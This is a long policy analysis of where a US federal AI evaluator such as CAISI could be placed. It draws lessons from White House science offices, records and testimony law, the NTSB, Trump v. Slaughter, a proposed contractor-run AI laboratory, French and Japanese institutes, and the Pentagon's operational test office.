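Some people told the Associated Press that placing CAISI closer to Trump could bring it more money and prominence. CAISI needs the money, as Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. But OSTP has little to share, since Congress gave the whole office less than $8 million in fiscal 2024. Kratsios would have to persuade the budget office and Congress to fund CAISI, and he was already making its case to Congress in July, when it reported only through Commerce.

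The Executive Office has no laboratories for testing models, so a complete transfer would require building secure computing facilities there or paying to use another agency's. The October plan avoids this problem by leaving most of the testers at NIST. It has a smaller drawback, because the three officials would spend less time with the testers and could lose touch with the details.

### What happened to Nixon's scientists

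Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages AI work at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in institutions this powerful. Past presidents have tried keeping such experts close to them.

Dwight Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its members were mostly scientists from universities and industry who advised part-time. In 1962 John Kennedy added a permanent staff, the Office of Science and Technology. The arrangement could work very well. After Rachel Carson attacked the careless use of pesticides in *Silent Spring*, Kennedy asked the committee to study the question. In 1963 it recommended that the government aim to end the use of toxic pesticides that persist in the environment. Kennedy published the report, although the Department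 of Agriculture had objected to the committee's approach.

In 1969 Richard Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, asked the physicist Richard Garwin to lead a panel on the supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was developing largely at public expense. The panel advised the government to stop funding the project. Nixon decided to continue it, and the White House kept the panel's report secret.

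Garwin also belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee. In 1970 he testified to Congress against the supersonic transport, relying on public information instead of the secret report. Other scientists who had advised the White House opposed Nixon's missile defence plan in public. Congress stopped funding the supersonic transport in March 1971.

After winning re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the committee members' resignations and appointed nobody to replace them. In January 1973 he sent Congress a plan to abolish the Office of Science and Technology as well. Congress let the plan take effect that summer, and the director of the National Science Foundation also became science adviser.

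Nixon said he wanted a smaller Executive Office and could get scientific advice from the departments. This was partly true, since the same plan abolished the offices for emergency preparedness and space policy, which had not embarrassed him over the airliner. But the scientists' public opposition had also angered the White House, and that very likely made it easier to remove them.

Garwin's panel had enough access to get its finding to the White House months before Nixon announced his decision, but Nixon had other reasons to build the aircraft, including jobs and national prestige. Garwin had more effect when he spoke to Congress. He could do that because he had a full-time job at IBM and risked only a part-time advisory seat. An evaluator's salaried staff would risk their careers, and even if nobody threatened them, they would have the same incentive as Prendergast's yes-men to agree with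 their superiors.

Kennedy's use of the same committee shows that working in the White House need not silence experts. They do, however, depend on how much bad news one President will accept. Trump has asked a modern successor of the committee, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on AI risks. The council's members include Sacks, who has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

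### How long White House offices last

Congress restored a science office in 1976. Lawmakers had argued for much of the time since 1973 that a President needed his own scientific advice, and Gerald Ford agreed. The law he signed that May created OSTP, whose director the Senate must confirm. It also made the office much harder to abolish. Nixon had abolished the earlier office through a procedure that let a President reorganise agencies unless Congress objected, but that authority lapsed in 1984, so a President who wants to close OSTP today needs Congress to pass a law.

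Trahan made a similar point about the Super Intelligence Force, telling CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, according to the Hindustan Times. CAISI has no statute either, so putting it in the White House would leave it with a weak legal foundation and leaders who change at least every eight years.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis studied how often agencies survive political change. He found that 62% of the agencies the government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. Lewis was responding to Herbert Kaufman, who had found in 1976 that 148 of 175 federal organisations operating in 1923 still existed in 1973. Kaufman's method missed any organisation that was created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so Lewis tracked agencies from their creation.

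Lewis then used duration models, which estimate how likely an agency that has survived so far is to end in the next period. These models can include agencies that still existed when the study ended, without treating them as permanent. He found that an agency's risk of termination was higher after the party that had created it lost power to the other party, and concluded that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination.

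The 62% is an average across the whole executive branch, and the closure rate for White House offices is probably higher. A new President has few obligations to his predecessor's staff and can rearrange much of the White House without a new law. But Presidents also deliberately put temporary projects in the Executive Office, and some of those offices would have closed on schedule anywhere. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the location from the reason for choosing it.

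Lewis also left out advisory commissions and research institutions, so his data do not cover bodies like Nixon's committee or a testing laboratory. Any count of terminations also depends on how the researcher treats name changes. Much of the US AI Safety Institute's work continued after Lutnick's 2025 overhaul, but a researcher might count the overhaul as the end of one agency and the start of another.

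Cairncross's office illustrates the danger. In 2018 John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator. Critics in both parties thought this left nobody in charge, and in January 2021 Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director by law. CAISI's officials may now report to this office and the science office, which are both established in statute because earlier versions were easy to abolish.

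A President can neglect a White House office even when a statute requires it to exist. After Trump took office in 2017, OSTP had no confirmed director for nearly two years, and its staff fell from about 130 under Obama to a few dozen. The White House pandemic preparedness office that Congress created in 2022 had almost no staff by mid-2025. An evaluator would recover from such neglect less easily than a policy office. A new President can hire policy advisers in a few months, but an evaluator that loses its testers also loses the programs they wrote, their knowledge of earlier models and their relationships with developers.

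White House staff also leave between elections. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the two AI advisers whom Trump appointed at the start of his second term, had both stepped down before November 2026. CAISI has had turnover at the top too, losing two directors while housed at NIST. But most of its testers stayed through those departures, and they would have been more exposed to turnover if their own jobs had been in the White House.

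### Which records become public

The secret report on the supersonic transport also led to one of the main court rulings on White House records. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency. Two citizens requested Garwin's report, and the White House refused, arguing that the Office of Science and Technology was part of the President's staff. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the office was an agency because it evaluated federal science programmes as well as advising the President. The government released the report later that year, after Congress had already stopped funding the aircraft.

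Congress extended the Freedom of Information Act to the Executive Office in 1974. Lawmakers explained that they did not mean to include the President's immediate staff or units whose only function is to advise and assist him, and the Supreme Court adopted that reading in 1980. An evaluator in the White House could therefore be subject to public records requests or exempt from them, depending on where it sits and what it does.

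| Possible place for an evaluator | Must it answer records requests? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes | It is an ordinary agency |
| OSTP | Yes | It does more than advise the President |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Probably | Congress gave it duties of its own, such as reviewing agencies' cyber budgets |
| National Security Council staff | No | An appeals court ruled in 1996 that the council is not an agency |
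| White House Office, including the chief of staff | No | It is the President's immediate staff |

The Super Intelligence Force probably falls outside the Act as well. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the same appeals court considered a task force on regulation that Ronald Reagan had put under his vice president and that included Cabinet members. The judges looked at how close the group was to the President, how much authority he had given it and whether it had its own structure, and decided that it was not an agency under the Act. The departments whose officials sit on Clayton's task force still have to answer requests for their own records.

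A separate law requires many advisory groups with outside members to hold public meetings and share their papers. It probably does not apply if Sacks and Rice only take part in discussions, because judges considering Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force held in 2005 that outsiders do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto.

The Act would not make all of an evaluator's work public, even at NIST. Officials can withhold classified material, companies' trade secrets and the discussions that lead up to a decision. But they usually have to separate the facts from those discussions and release the facts unless another exemption covers them. This matters for an evaluator because most of its output is factual.

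Communications with the President's advisers have stronger protection from disclosure. In a 1997 case about former Agriculture Secretary Mike Espy, an appeals court held that the President's privilege can cover a whole document, including the facts in it, if his close advisers or their staff wrote or requested it while preparing advice for him. The White House could use this to withhold a CAISI briefing that Kratsios had requested for Trump. The raw test results at NIST would be harder to protect this way, because the testers would have produced them whether or not the President needed advice.

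Kratsios's two jobs make the line difficult to draw. *Senate Hearing 119-284* lists him as both director of OSTP and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. As director he works in an agency that answers records requests, while as assistant he is on the President's own staff. The White House text shows that when Trump gave him a role in the testing framework in June, Trump used the assistant title. An official who wanted to keep a finding private could argue that CAISI had sent it to the assistant and not to the director.

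Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can begin requesting papers from the President's staff five years after he leaves office, and he can restrict some of them for up to twelve years. The papers would be useful to historians, but AI developers would have replaced the models evaluated long before then.

### Who has to testify

Congress can usually get the heads of OSTP and the National Cyber Director's office to appear, because the Senate confirms both and Congress funds their offices, but it may not get everything it asks for. At a House hearing in January 2026, members could question Kratsios about federal AI policy but could not find out what advice he had given. He said he had no personal involvement in the government's purchase of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and declined to say whether he had recently discussed the matter with the President or the Justice Department (Lima-Strong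 2026, *Transcript*).

Wiles could probably avoid appearing before Congress at all. Since the Nixon administration, the Justice Department has claimed that Congress cannot force a President's closest advisers to testify about their official work. Federal trial judges rejected the claim in cases about George W. Bush's former counsel Harriet Miers in 2008 and Trump's former counsel Don McGahn in 2019. No appeals court ruled on the claim in either dispute, so advisers still rely on it.

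The three CAISI officials are too junior to claim that immunity, but their superiors could still instruct them not to describe a briefing for the President. That briefing may be the most important event for Congress to examine if it wants to know whether officials ignored a warning.

These rules make OSTP a better White House home for an evaluator than the National Security Council staff or the chief of staff's office. An evaluator there would have less privacy, so officials might be less willing to include it in their discussions. Toh argued that decisions about AI safety should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". An evaluator that reports to Wiles would have the shortest possible line to the President, but the public would have almost no way to compare its findings with what he decided.

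### France's institute without a laboratory

France steers AI evaluation from the center of government but leaves the testing elsewhere. In January 2025 it set up the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA). The Prime Minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security steers the institute jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises.

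INESIA is a network of four members, not a separate legal body. Two of the members are the national cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the Prime Minister's secretariat, and Inria, a public computing research institute. The others are the national measurement and testing laboratory, the closest French equivalent of NIST, and a government team that gives regulators technical help on digital services. The secretariat can therefore set priorities across security and research without hiring new testers or moving existing ones.

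Like this arrangement, the October plan would place a few people near the head of government and leave the testers where they were. But the French secretariat is a permanent organisation with many career officials, and INESIA continued after François Bayrou, who was Prime Minister when France created it, lost office in September 2025. A change of President removes far more of the senior staff in the White House.

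The French hosts share the problems of other host agencies. The security secretariat is used to working in secret, and the enterprise directorate exists to help French companies, much as Commerce helps American ones. Joint control may let each check the other, or let each delay a report that the other wants to release. INESIA's closeness to the Prime Minister also has not yet faced the kind of test that CAISI faced over Fable, since there is no well-known case in which French ministers had to choose between its findings and the launch of a commercial model.

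An American version would need an office whose staff stay when the President leaves. The Office of Management and Budget is the closest example in the Executive Office, because most of its several hundred staff are civil servants. OSTP would need a similar permanent core before CAISI's testers could expect the same person to read their reports after an election.

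## Placing the evaluator outside the departments

An evaluator outside the departments would not report to a secretary who has an industry to promote, and most of its staff would stay when the President left. Congress could create it as an independent agency with its own head and budget, or a department could pay a university or a non-profit company to run it as a laboratory.

### A safety board inside the department it criticised

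The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an obvious model for an independent agency, because it investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot regulate. Its work began in 1926, when Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate aircraft accidents, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1967, when Congress gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation, it put the Board there too. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs and whose mistakes the Board might have to expose.

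In June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door in flight near Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended changes to the door, which the FAA could have made compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. Executives at the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, persuaded the FAA not to issue one, according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*, and the company sent airlines a bulletin recommending less fundamental changes. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* described a "gentleman's agreement" that let the company fix the door on its own schedule. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door and crashed near Paris, killing 346 people. Three days later the FAA issued a directive, which the NTSB reviewed in *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974).

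That December Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, and the Board left the department the following April. According to the conference report, being a subordinate agency "undercuts" the Board's work, because many of its investigations involved other government agencies and some would end in severe criticism of them. The Senate, which had proposed the change, concluded that the Board should be "totally separate and independent".

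The DC-10 case only partly supports that reasoning. The Board made its recommendation in 1972, while it was still inside the department, and the FAA chose the manufacturer's plan instead. A separate Board could not have ordered a new door either. Separation makes it easier for investigators to criticise an agency but doesn't make the agency act on the criticism.

### Recommendations that need an answer

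Another part of the 1974 act dealt more directly with that problem by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to answer every safety recommendation in writing within 90 days. He had to give a timetable for carrying out any recommendation he accepted and explain in detail why he refused any part of one. The Board had to publicly announce each recommendation and each reply, and make copies available. If that rule had existed in 1972, the department would have had to defend the agreement with McDonnell Douglas in public while there was still time to change the door.

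Congress also let the Board summon witnesses, enter accident sites and inspect records, and the Board could get help from a court if anyone refused. The Board could rely on the department's investigators in some cases, but had to do the work itself if there were early signs of a government failure. Nobody could use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Board had to keep trade secrets confidential, but could disclose them to protect public health or safety after the company had a chance to comment. An evaluator that holds results on unreleased AI models would need a similar rule.

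The Board reported in 2024 that recipients had implemented 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed. This is a good record for a body that cannot give orders, but the figure leaves out almost 3,000 recommendations that were still open, and companies would have made some of the changes anyway.

Congress could require the Secretary of Commerce or the director of the NSA to answer an AI evaluator's findings in the same way. The deadline would have to be days rather than months, because the government has at most 30 days with a model before its release to other partners. They might also find it easier to refuse, because an evaluator often warns about harm that has not happened, while the Board usually investigates a crash that everyone has seen.

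Congress can impose a duty to reply without creating a separate agency. It could have imposed one on the Secretary of Transportation while the Board was still in his department, and it could do the same for CAISI in Commerce.

### The dismissals at the Safety Board

The Board has five members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The law allows the President to remove a member only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to Democracy Forward, a legal group that represents one of the members Trump dismissed.

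That member is Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the Board's vice chair, whom Trump fired in early May 2025 (CBS News, *Trump White House fires Biden-appointed vice chair of NTSB*, 2025). Brown's lawyers say he received no explanation. When he sued, the administration argued that his legal protection was unconstitutional, according to Fortune (2025). The Senate confirmed his replacement 50 to 45 in February 2026, while the case was still open (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026).

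In March 2026 Trump dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican. This time the White House gave reasons, including that he had missed too many Board meetings. Fortune (2026) reported that Inman denied the allegations and called his dismissal "a political hit job". His removal left the Board with three members, the minimum it legally needs to act. The President could still change who ran the Board fifty years after Congress separated it from its department.

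### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court changed the law on these dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June. Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition regulator. Trump fired her in March 2025, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute allowed removal on the same three grounds as the Safety Board's.

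The Supreme Court upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the commission mainly helped Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power. In 2026 the Court struck down the protection 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of the older decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who cannot answer for subordinates he is unable to dismiss. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and Roberts considered all of these powers executive.

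Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be exempt. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

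Roberts left an opening that could matter to an AI evaluator. He accepted that an agency with "no part of the executive power" need not follow the rule. He also contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may serve only to help Congress legislate. All six justices in the majority except Clarence Thomas joined that passage.

An evaluator that only tests models and writes reports might fit this description, but CAISI in its current form probably does not. It negotiates agreements with companies and represents the United States abroad, and its findings are meant to inform the President's officials as well as Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the President. The safest way to protect an evaluator's head from dismissal would therefore be to make the evaluator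 part of Congress's staff, like the Government Accountability Office, although the White House could then easily leave it out of meetings.

| What the evaluator does | Could Congress protect its head from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Studies models and reports to Congress | Possibly |
| Tests models and advises the President's officials | Doubtful |
| Fines developers, licenses auditors or decides disputes | Almost certainly not |

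The Court has not ruled on a body like CAISI, so these answers are inferences from the opinion. They suggest that making an evaluator less dependent on developers could make it more dependent on the President. If Congress gave the evaluator a legal right to test every advanced model and the power to fine companies that refused, the evaluator would be enforcing a law against private parties, which the Supreme Court treats as executive work.

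The Safety Board has a similar problem because it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. This looks like the in-house judging that Roberts called executive, so Brown has a harder case than he would if the board only investigated. A judge had put his job-protection claim on hold until the *Slaughter* ruling but let his racial discrimination claim proceed (Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability*).

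Congress might find it easier to protect an evaluator's director from removal inside a department than outside one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether Congress can limit the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. In older cases, the Court let Congress do so for some inferior officers whom a department head had appointed. CAISI's director might be an inferior officer, since he works under the director of NIST. But the reasoning in *Slaughter* casts doubt on those older cases too, so Congress could not rely on them with much confidence.

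### Who appoints and who reviews

Dismissal is only one way to control an agency. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), the political scientist Jennifer Selin distinguished two kinds of independence. She recorded 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies and used them in a statistical model to estimate how independent each agency was.

Her first measure covers limits on the choice of an agency's leaders, such as fixed terms, party balance, required qualifications and protection from dismissal. The second covers limits on political review of the agency's decisions, for example whether the White House must approve its rules or its testimony. Selin measured legal provisions, which officials do not always follow. For example, Brown's dismissal did not change the protection that the Safety Board's members had on paper.

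*Slaughter* weakened the first kind of independence much more than the second. The Board's 1974 act bars any official from requiring the Board to submit its testimony or budget request for approval before sending it to Congress. The President may now be able to fire a member for unwelcome testimony, but the act still stops his staff from demanding to edit it first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

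One such procedure, a quorum, may be less useful than it appears. If an agency needs a minimum number of members to act, the Senate can gain influence by refusing to confirm the President's nominees. But a President could also silence the agency by dismissing members until too few remained to act. An evaluator with only a month to test a model could not wait for the Senate to confirm replacements.

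Trump had already increased political review in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. He told independent regulatory agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review and to consult its policy staff regularly. The budget director would set performance standards for the agencies' heads and could adjust the agencies' spending, within the law. Trump also barred executive-branch employees from taking official legal positions that contradict his own or the Attorney General's.

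Most of the order applies to regulators, which it defines by a list in an older statute. The Safety Board is not on that list, and most of the order probably wouldn't apply to an evaluator that wrote no rules either. However, a later order could cover the evaluator, whose head would risk dismissal by resisting. The evaluator would be safer if Congress wrote its right to publish into law, since an executive order cannot override a statute.

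### A National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a contractor-run laboratory that the Department of Commerce would sponsor as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test them for security risks, develop methods for international standards and advise on export controls. It would do long-term research as well as urgent tests, and draw on both when advising the government on which AI systems to buy.

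The main argument for the laboratory is recruitment. According to the federation, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A contractor could pay more than the civil service and hire faster. It could not match the best company offers, but the federation thinks some researchers would accept less money to work on important problems and be free to publish. It notes that many leading researchers in industry have been looking for university jobs, although these pay far less.

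A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored FFRDC with about 700 staff. Its annual budget is about $130 million, 13 times what Congress gave CAISI in fiscal 2026. Even that budget would not cover building many large models from scratch, but the laboratory would mostly test models that companies had already trained.

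CAISI would oversee the laboratory, partly because federal rules require a sponsor to have enough in-house expertise to judge an FFRDC's work. The laboratory could therefore add to CAISI but not replace it. If the best testers left CAISI for better pay at the laboratory, the remaining staff might not understand the results well enough to defend them to the Secretary.

### What the sponsor controls

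The laboratory's scientists would not be federal employees, so the Secretary of Commerce could not dismiss them directly. He could still influence their work, because under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, government offices would request studies and his department would approve them. If he did not want to know whether a Chinese company's model had improved after he approved its chip purchases, his staff could choose not to commission the test.

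The department would also control most of the money. An FFRDC agreement lasts at most five years before renewal, and the laboratory would rely on Congress and its sponsor for steady funding. Five years is longer than most political appointees stay, which gives the scientists some security. But the contractor would want the agreement renewed, and its managers might soften a report without any instruction from Commerce.

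An FFRDC's freedom to publish depends on its contract. Federal rules require it to work in the public interest and to disclose its affairs to its sponsor, but they don't give it a general right to publish. Public reports from the Software Engineering Institute, for example, typically carry a notice of approval for release. If Commerce wanted to use the freedom to publish to attract researchers, it would have to write that freedom into the contract and set a deadline for any security review.

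A good sponsor leaves most technical choices to the laboratory. The federation cites a panel of experts who thought sponsors should set "the what" and let laboratories decide "the how". NASA works roughly this way with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. Concerns about how the Department of Energy managed its laboratories led to more oversight, and then to complaints about micromanagement. A sponsor that decides "the how" can also get the answer it wants by insisting on an easier test.

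The proposed laboratory would also have Commerce's conflicts of interest. The federation expects the laboratory to support export promotion, so the same organisation would test American models and help to sell them abroad. A contractor with no AI products of its own would reduce the risk of favouring one company, but not of favouring American companies over foreign ones.

### Japan's institute

In February 2024, Japan opened its AI Safety Institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency that also works on cybersecurity and runs examinations for computer engineers. The agency falls under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, but it has its own legal identity and employs its own staff outside the ministry.

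The arrangement is closer to an FFRDC than to the American Safety Board. The minister appoints the agency's head, sets its goals for several years at a time and provides much of its money. The agency has more freedom in its daily work than a ministry bureau would, but the minister still controls its direction. Like Commerce, the ministry wants its country's technology companies to succeed.

Japan partly made up for the distance by creating a council of ministries, coordinated by the Cabinet Office, to connect the institute to the rest of the government. But the institute is best known for guides on how to evaluate AI systems and look for their weaknesses, which are less likely to cause a dispute than a warning about a named company's model. There is no well-known case of a minister trying to stop it from publishing one, so its record is little evidence of how well the arrangement would protect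 it.

### The price of separation

An independent agency has no Cabinet member to argue for it. The Safety Board manages without one partly because plane crashes draw the attention of Congress and the press, but an AI evaluator whose warnings were heeded would have no disaster to draw that attention. A contractor-run laboratory would have the Secretary of Commerce to argue for it, but its findings would have to pass through the laboratory's head, CAISI's director, the director of NIST and then the Secretary. If each passed on 90% of the findings they received, 66% would reach the President, compared with 73% from CAISI today if its director did not also run NIST.

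Separate bodies also take a long time to create. In 1990 Congress set up the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates chemical accidents much as the NTSB investigates transport accidents. According to *Chemical safety board* (Crow, 1998), Congress gave it no money for years, largely because the Clinton administration thought it would duplicate existing work. The board began work only in 1998. A new AI agency would face the same objection, since CAISI and the NSA already test models.

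A laboratory could start sooner. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, and Commerce's existing one, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from the first public notice to the contract. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, get the plan through a White House procurement office and choose a contractor. Developers would probably still release several generations of models before the laboratory tested its first model.

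Classified work would be harder for an evaluator outside the departments. The agency that holds classified information decides who needs to see it, so even someone with the right security clearance can be refused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles nuclear secrets, but it inherited that work and many of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. A new AI agency would have to build its own secure rooms and negotiate access separately with the NSA and the Department of Energy.

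An FFRDC's staff can hold security clearances, as the scientists at Los Alamos do, and the Federation of American Scientists expects some staff at its proposed laboratory to need them. The staff could do much of their work on AI models without secret information. For work on cyberattacks, however, the NSA could refuse to show them the classified process for deciding which models the June 2026 order covers.

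## Giving a body inside a department a direct line to the top

An evaluator inside a department has laboratories, lawyers and cleared staff at hand, and every day it sees secrets that an outside body would have to negotiate for. But its findings are diluted at each layer of management. Congress can shorten that route by leaving the evaluator in the department and giving its head a legal right to bypass the officials between the evaluator and the top. It did this for the Pentagon's weapons testers in 1983, long enough ago that the strengths and gaps of that right are now fairly clear.

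### The problem of 1983

In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. In the early 1980s the Army, Navy and Air Force ran these tests on weapons they had already decided they wanted. Testers had to report bad results to officers who were trying to get the weapon built, and Congress relied on the same officers for information. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), lawmakers stepped in because the services seemed to be testing weapons inadequately and Congress was not getting the information it needed to oversee them. Two notorious cases were the M16 rifle, which had jammed on soldiers in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that was doing badly in the Army's tests.

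The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), according to a letter to the Pentagon that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released. The Pentagon had opposed the new post and did not fill it until 1985.

### What the law gives the test director

Congress set out the job of the Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, "solely on the basis of fitness" and from civilian life, which rules out a serving officer who hopes for promotion. The President can dismiss the director but has to give both houses of Congress the reasons.

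The director may take views directly to the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary "without obtaining the approval or concurrence of any other official" in the department. A general who dislikes a finding can argue against it to the Secretary but cannot keep the Secretary from hearing it. The director and the staff are also independent of everyone in the department who buys weapons. Congress barred the director from running developmental tests, which engineers use while they are still designing a weapon. Otherwise the director might have to report the failure of a weapon he had helped to build.

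The director also needs information to report. The services must promptly send the director the results of all their operational tests, accept observers and open their records and data, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*. The services still run the tests, and each weapons programme pays for its own, which is how an office of about a hundred people could oversee more than 250 programmes. CAISI has no similar arrangement. Developers choose what to show it, and the NSA doesn't have to share its test results.

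The director reports to the department's leaders and to Congress at the same time, by 31 January each year. The Secretary can comment on the report but has no right to edit it before it is submitted. If the report is classified, Congress must also receive an unclassified version.

An AI evaluator would most want to copy a provision in a companion law on production. The Pentagon normally buys a small first batch of a major weapon. Officials cannot approve full production until the Secretary and the defence committees in Congress have received the director's report on whether the testing was adequate and the weapon is fit for combat. If officials want to use the weapon sooner, the director must report as soon as possible, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. The director cannot veto production, but the rule normally ensures that the Secretary has the finding before full production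 is approved. By contrast, nobody had to wait for CAISI's findings before taking Fable offline.

### The test office's record

The Sergeant York was the new office's first big case. The Army planned to buy 618 of the guns. After tests in 1985, the first director, John Krings, reported that the gun did not protect friendly forces adequately in simulated combat and was out of order too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. Krings's report was not the only reason, since newspapers had been ridiculing the gun and many in Congress wanted it gone. But Krings gave Weinberger a technical judgment from someone with no stake in saving the gun, which the Army could not have given him.

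In 1997 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied the test office's part in 13 weapons programmes. It found that the office was working roughly as Congress had intended and had made operational tests more realistic and thorough. It concluded that the office's effectiveness depended on its independence and its authority to report directly to Congress. However, case studies cannot show what the services would have done without a test director.

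Programme managers have long complained that the office delays their programmes and raises their costs. In December 2025 GAO noted that they cite problems discovered during testing as one cause of delay. This is a poor argument against testing, because the weapons had those problems before anyone tested them. The better complaint is that the director sometimes demands more tests than a decision requires. GAO examined this complaint in 2015 and found significant disputes over operational testing in 42 of the 454 programmes the office had overseen in five years. It judged the resulting cost increases and delays to be limited.

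The complaint would be stronger in AI because a developer can leave a voluntary scheme, whereas a military service cannot refuse to have its major weapons tested. A month's delay also matters more to a company whose rivals are about to launch than to an army that will keep a tank for 40 years.

### The cut of May 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted on the complaint. In his memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior civilian leaders on leave, ended its contractor support within a week and chose a Navy testing official, Carroll Quade, to run it. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

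He argued that troops are also at risk when a useful weapon arrives late. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said that November, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed that the cut could speed up deliveries, but feared the loss of independent oversight.

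The office had 126 authorised civilian positions before the memo, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff, some of them in uniform. Some accounts describe a cut of about half and others a cut of three-quarters because they start from different figures.

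By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian positions, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The group that assesses cyber risks had nine of its original ten, while the group for land weapons had five of its original 19. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or completed tests. Staff told GAO that they each had more work, some of it in unfamiliar fields, which raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a case where that had happened.

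Hegseth left the direct line in place, so the director could still go to the Secretary without anyone's permission. But Hegseth was the Secretary, and he had ordered the cut himself. A direct line protects a tester only from the officials between the tester and the head of the department.

The cut also exposed weaknesses that the statute does not make obvious. The office had a legal right to test data, but a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the collection. When Hegseth ended the contract support, the staff lost access to the data for about two months. He also abolished the senior deputies, whose rank, according to GAO, had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A right to see the Secretary does not replace these deputies, because the Secretary is absent from many of the meetings where the office needs someone senior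 enough to challenge a general.

Listing an evaluator's duties in a statute protects those duties, but it can make everything else the evaluator does look optional. That may be the most useful warning for anyone drafting a law on CAISI. Hegseth promised to keep what the law required and cut the rest, which his memo called "non-statutory". Section 139 does not expressly require the director to oversee projects on the Pentagon's faster buying route, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of them.

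### What has happened to the test office since

Congress responded with section 904 of its defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, along with money for outside research support. In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that GAO's audit showed he was not meeting these requirements. The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

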